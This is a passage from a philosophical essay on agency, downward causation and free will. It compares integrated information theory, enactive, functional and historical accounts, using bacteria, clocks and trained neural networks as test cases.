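Barnett and Seth's framework rejects downward causation. Because Y is calculated from X, Y's past adds nothing to a prediction of X that already uses X's past. Horibe and Suzuki defend only a weak form of downward causation, in which a system's organisation limits what its parts can do without introducing new forces. The two positions are compatible only if this constraint adds no information about the parts beyond what the past of the parts and the environment already provides.

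Horibe and Suzuki also require a system's goals to come from its own organisation. They classify bacteria as minimal agents and humans as the clearest case. Deep-learning systems, including language models, meet the first two conditions because they compress information and the result constrains what they do next. They fail only the third, because training fits them to an objective that someone else specified. Horibe and Suzuki think the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, fails because it does not compress information. That is debatable, because the angle of its arms summarises the state of a large machine in one number.

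This framework is conceptual, and Horibe and Suzuki report no new measurements. They suggest changing a system's circumstances to see whether it reorganises itself to preserve its metabolism. One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which suppresses genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. But this change took place in a population over generations, not in an individual bacterium. If that counts as self-reorganisation, we need a reason why retraining a network doesn't.

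### The view that only an integrated system can cause its actions

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) give a much stricter version of premise 3 in *Only what exists can cause*. According to integrated information theory, a system exists in its own right only if its integrated information is at a maximum, and they argue that only such a system can truly cause anything.

Tononi and colleagues compare two ways a hand might go up. A person may decide to raise it to ask a question, in which case the causal process begins in the part of the brain that supports the decision. Or a burst of activity in the spinal cord may raise it during deep sleep. The activity begins inside the body both times, but they hold that the person causes only the first movement. For free will, they also require the person to be aware of alternatives, weigh reasons, make a decision and control the action. A free choice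 can still be predictable on their view, because someone with strong reasons would freely make the same choice again. Predicting a movement from the readiness potential would therefore not rule out free will.

To apply the theory to computers, Tononi and colleagues describe a network of four logic gates and a 117-gate computer that simulates it. The two do the same thing, but the computer as a whole has no integrated information. Its memory registers and internal clock have some, but this stays the same whatever the computer is simulating. An odour-tracking network on an ordinary computer would therefore not cause its own actions, even if its simulated wiring had a high Φ. Tononi and colleagues leave open what would follow for computers whose circuits physically resemble a brain.

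A mechanical clock would presumably be a mere collection of parts, as rocks and cars are said to be. Deciding whether the bacterium is more than that would require calculating its integrated information, but it could have free will only if it could consciously consider alternatives.

This view explains why some self-generated movements do not belong to the person. But it also implies that a rock that rolls downhill and crushes a car does not cause the damage in the strict sense, and that while a person is conscious, the neurons that support the experience do not exist in their own right. Someone who does not already accept integrated information theory has little reason to accept these conclusions. Ordinary experiments that damage or stimulate neurons can still support premise 2 without settling this dispute.

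### Whether the origin of a goal matters

Enactive accounts connect goals with self-maintenance. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks. A bacterium that finds no food will eventually die. A clock doesn't need to show the right time to keep running, nor does an odour-tracking network need to find the source. Some enactive writers also emphasise the experience of one's own movement. *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* points out that Kelso's model can include this, because the coupling between baby and mobile depends partly on how the leg's movement feels.

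Self-maintenance gives premise 4 a basis in the system itself, but it can't be the whole answer. A flame keeps itself going by heating fresh fuel, yet it isn't an agent. People can also pursue goals that threaten their survival, as in a hunger strike. An enactive account therefore needs to explain how goals can arise from self-maintenance without always serving it. Horibe and Suzuki suggest building artificial systems that have to maintain their internal organisation in order to persist. On an enactive account, such a system would have a better claim to agency than a larger network trained in the usual way.

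Functional accounts, by contrast, hold that agency depends on whether a system pursues a goal flexibly, regardless of where the goal came from or how the system is wired. Suppose a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, identical to one that had evolved. It would swim towards food in the same way, although it had no ancestors. Potter and Mitchell's criterion of historicity implies that its movements would lack the usual meaning, while a functional account treats the two bacteria alike. This seems to be an advantage of the functional account, since no experiment on the two cells could tell them apart.

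By the same reasoning, if the trained network can find the source from many starting points and after many kinds of interference, then finding the source is its goal, even though its trainers chose it. A pendulum clock does poorly on this test because it restores its usual swing after a small push but doesn't correct its hands if someone moves them to the wrong time.

A functional account of agency risks finding goals everywhere. Horibe and Suzuki note that mathematicians can describe even a simple feedback device as making inferences about its surroundings, although that description comes from an observer. Defenders of the functional account can reply that flexibility is a matter of degree, and that experimenters can measure it by varying the circumstances. But if only behaviour matters, premise 1 is unnecessary. A feedforward network that behaved exactly like a recurrent one would be just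 as much an agent, and signatures of self-originated activity would not be evidence about whether either network was an agent.

### Causes that came before the system

Every internal cause has earlier causes outside the system. Training determined the odour-tracking network's weights, evolution shaped the bacterium, and a clockmaker built the clock. If we trace these causes back far enough, premise 1 seems to fail for all three, and for people too.

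Tononi and colleagues discuss several versions of this objection. Robert Sapolsky argues that genes and surroundings fully determine every human action. Galen Strawson and Derk Pereboom argue that free will is incoherent whether or not earlier causes determine our actions, because people do not control random events either.

Pereboom's four-case argument starts with a person whom others manipulate into acting. If that person is not responsible, and manipulation is not relevantly different from ordinary causes, then nobody is responsible for an action that earlier events determined. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) replies that direct manipulation is relevantly different because it undermines the person's ability to act intentionally.

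A similar distinction applies to networks. If an experimenter overwrites the odour-tracking network's activity to force a left turn, the turn no longer depends on what the network has detected. A left turn does depend on what the network has detected if training gave it a tendency to turn left after losing the scent. Both turns have causes outside the network, but only the second results from the network's own processing.

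Potter and Mitchell think an organism's history gives it reasons of its own, so they do not regard that history as a threat to its agency. Tononi and colleagues add that people can change what they will later want. Someone who decides to study medicine, for example, changes their brain, and with it their later values and decisions. A network whose weights stay fixed after training cannot change itself in this way, although one that keeps learning could.

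If agency requires a cause with no outside origin, the objection from earlier causes succeeds, but then people, bacteria and networks all lack agency and no measurement could distinguish them. If agency requires only that a system's own goals control its present actions, earlier causes do not rule it out. The relevant difference between evolution and training is then that evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, while training favours whatever the trainers reward. Potter and Mitchell do not restrict agency to living things, so on their account a network whose training rewarded it for keeping itself going could count as an agent.
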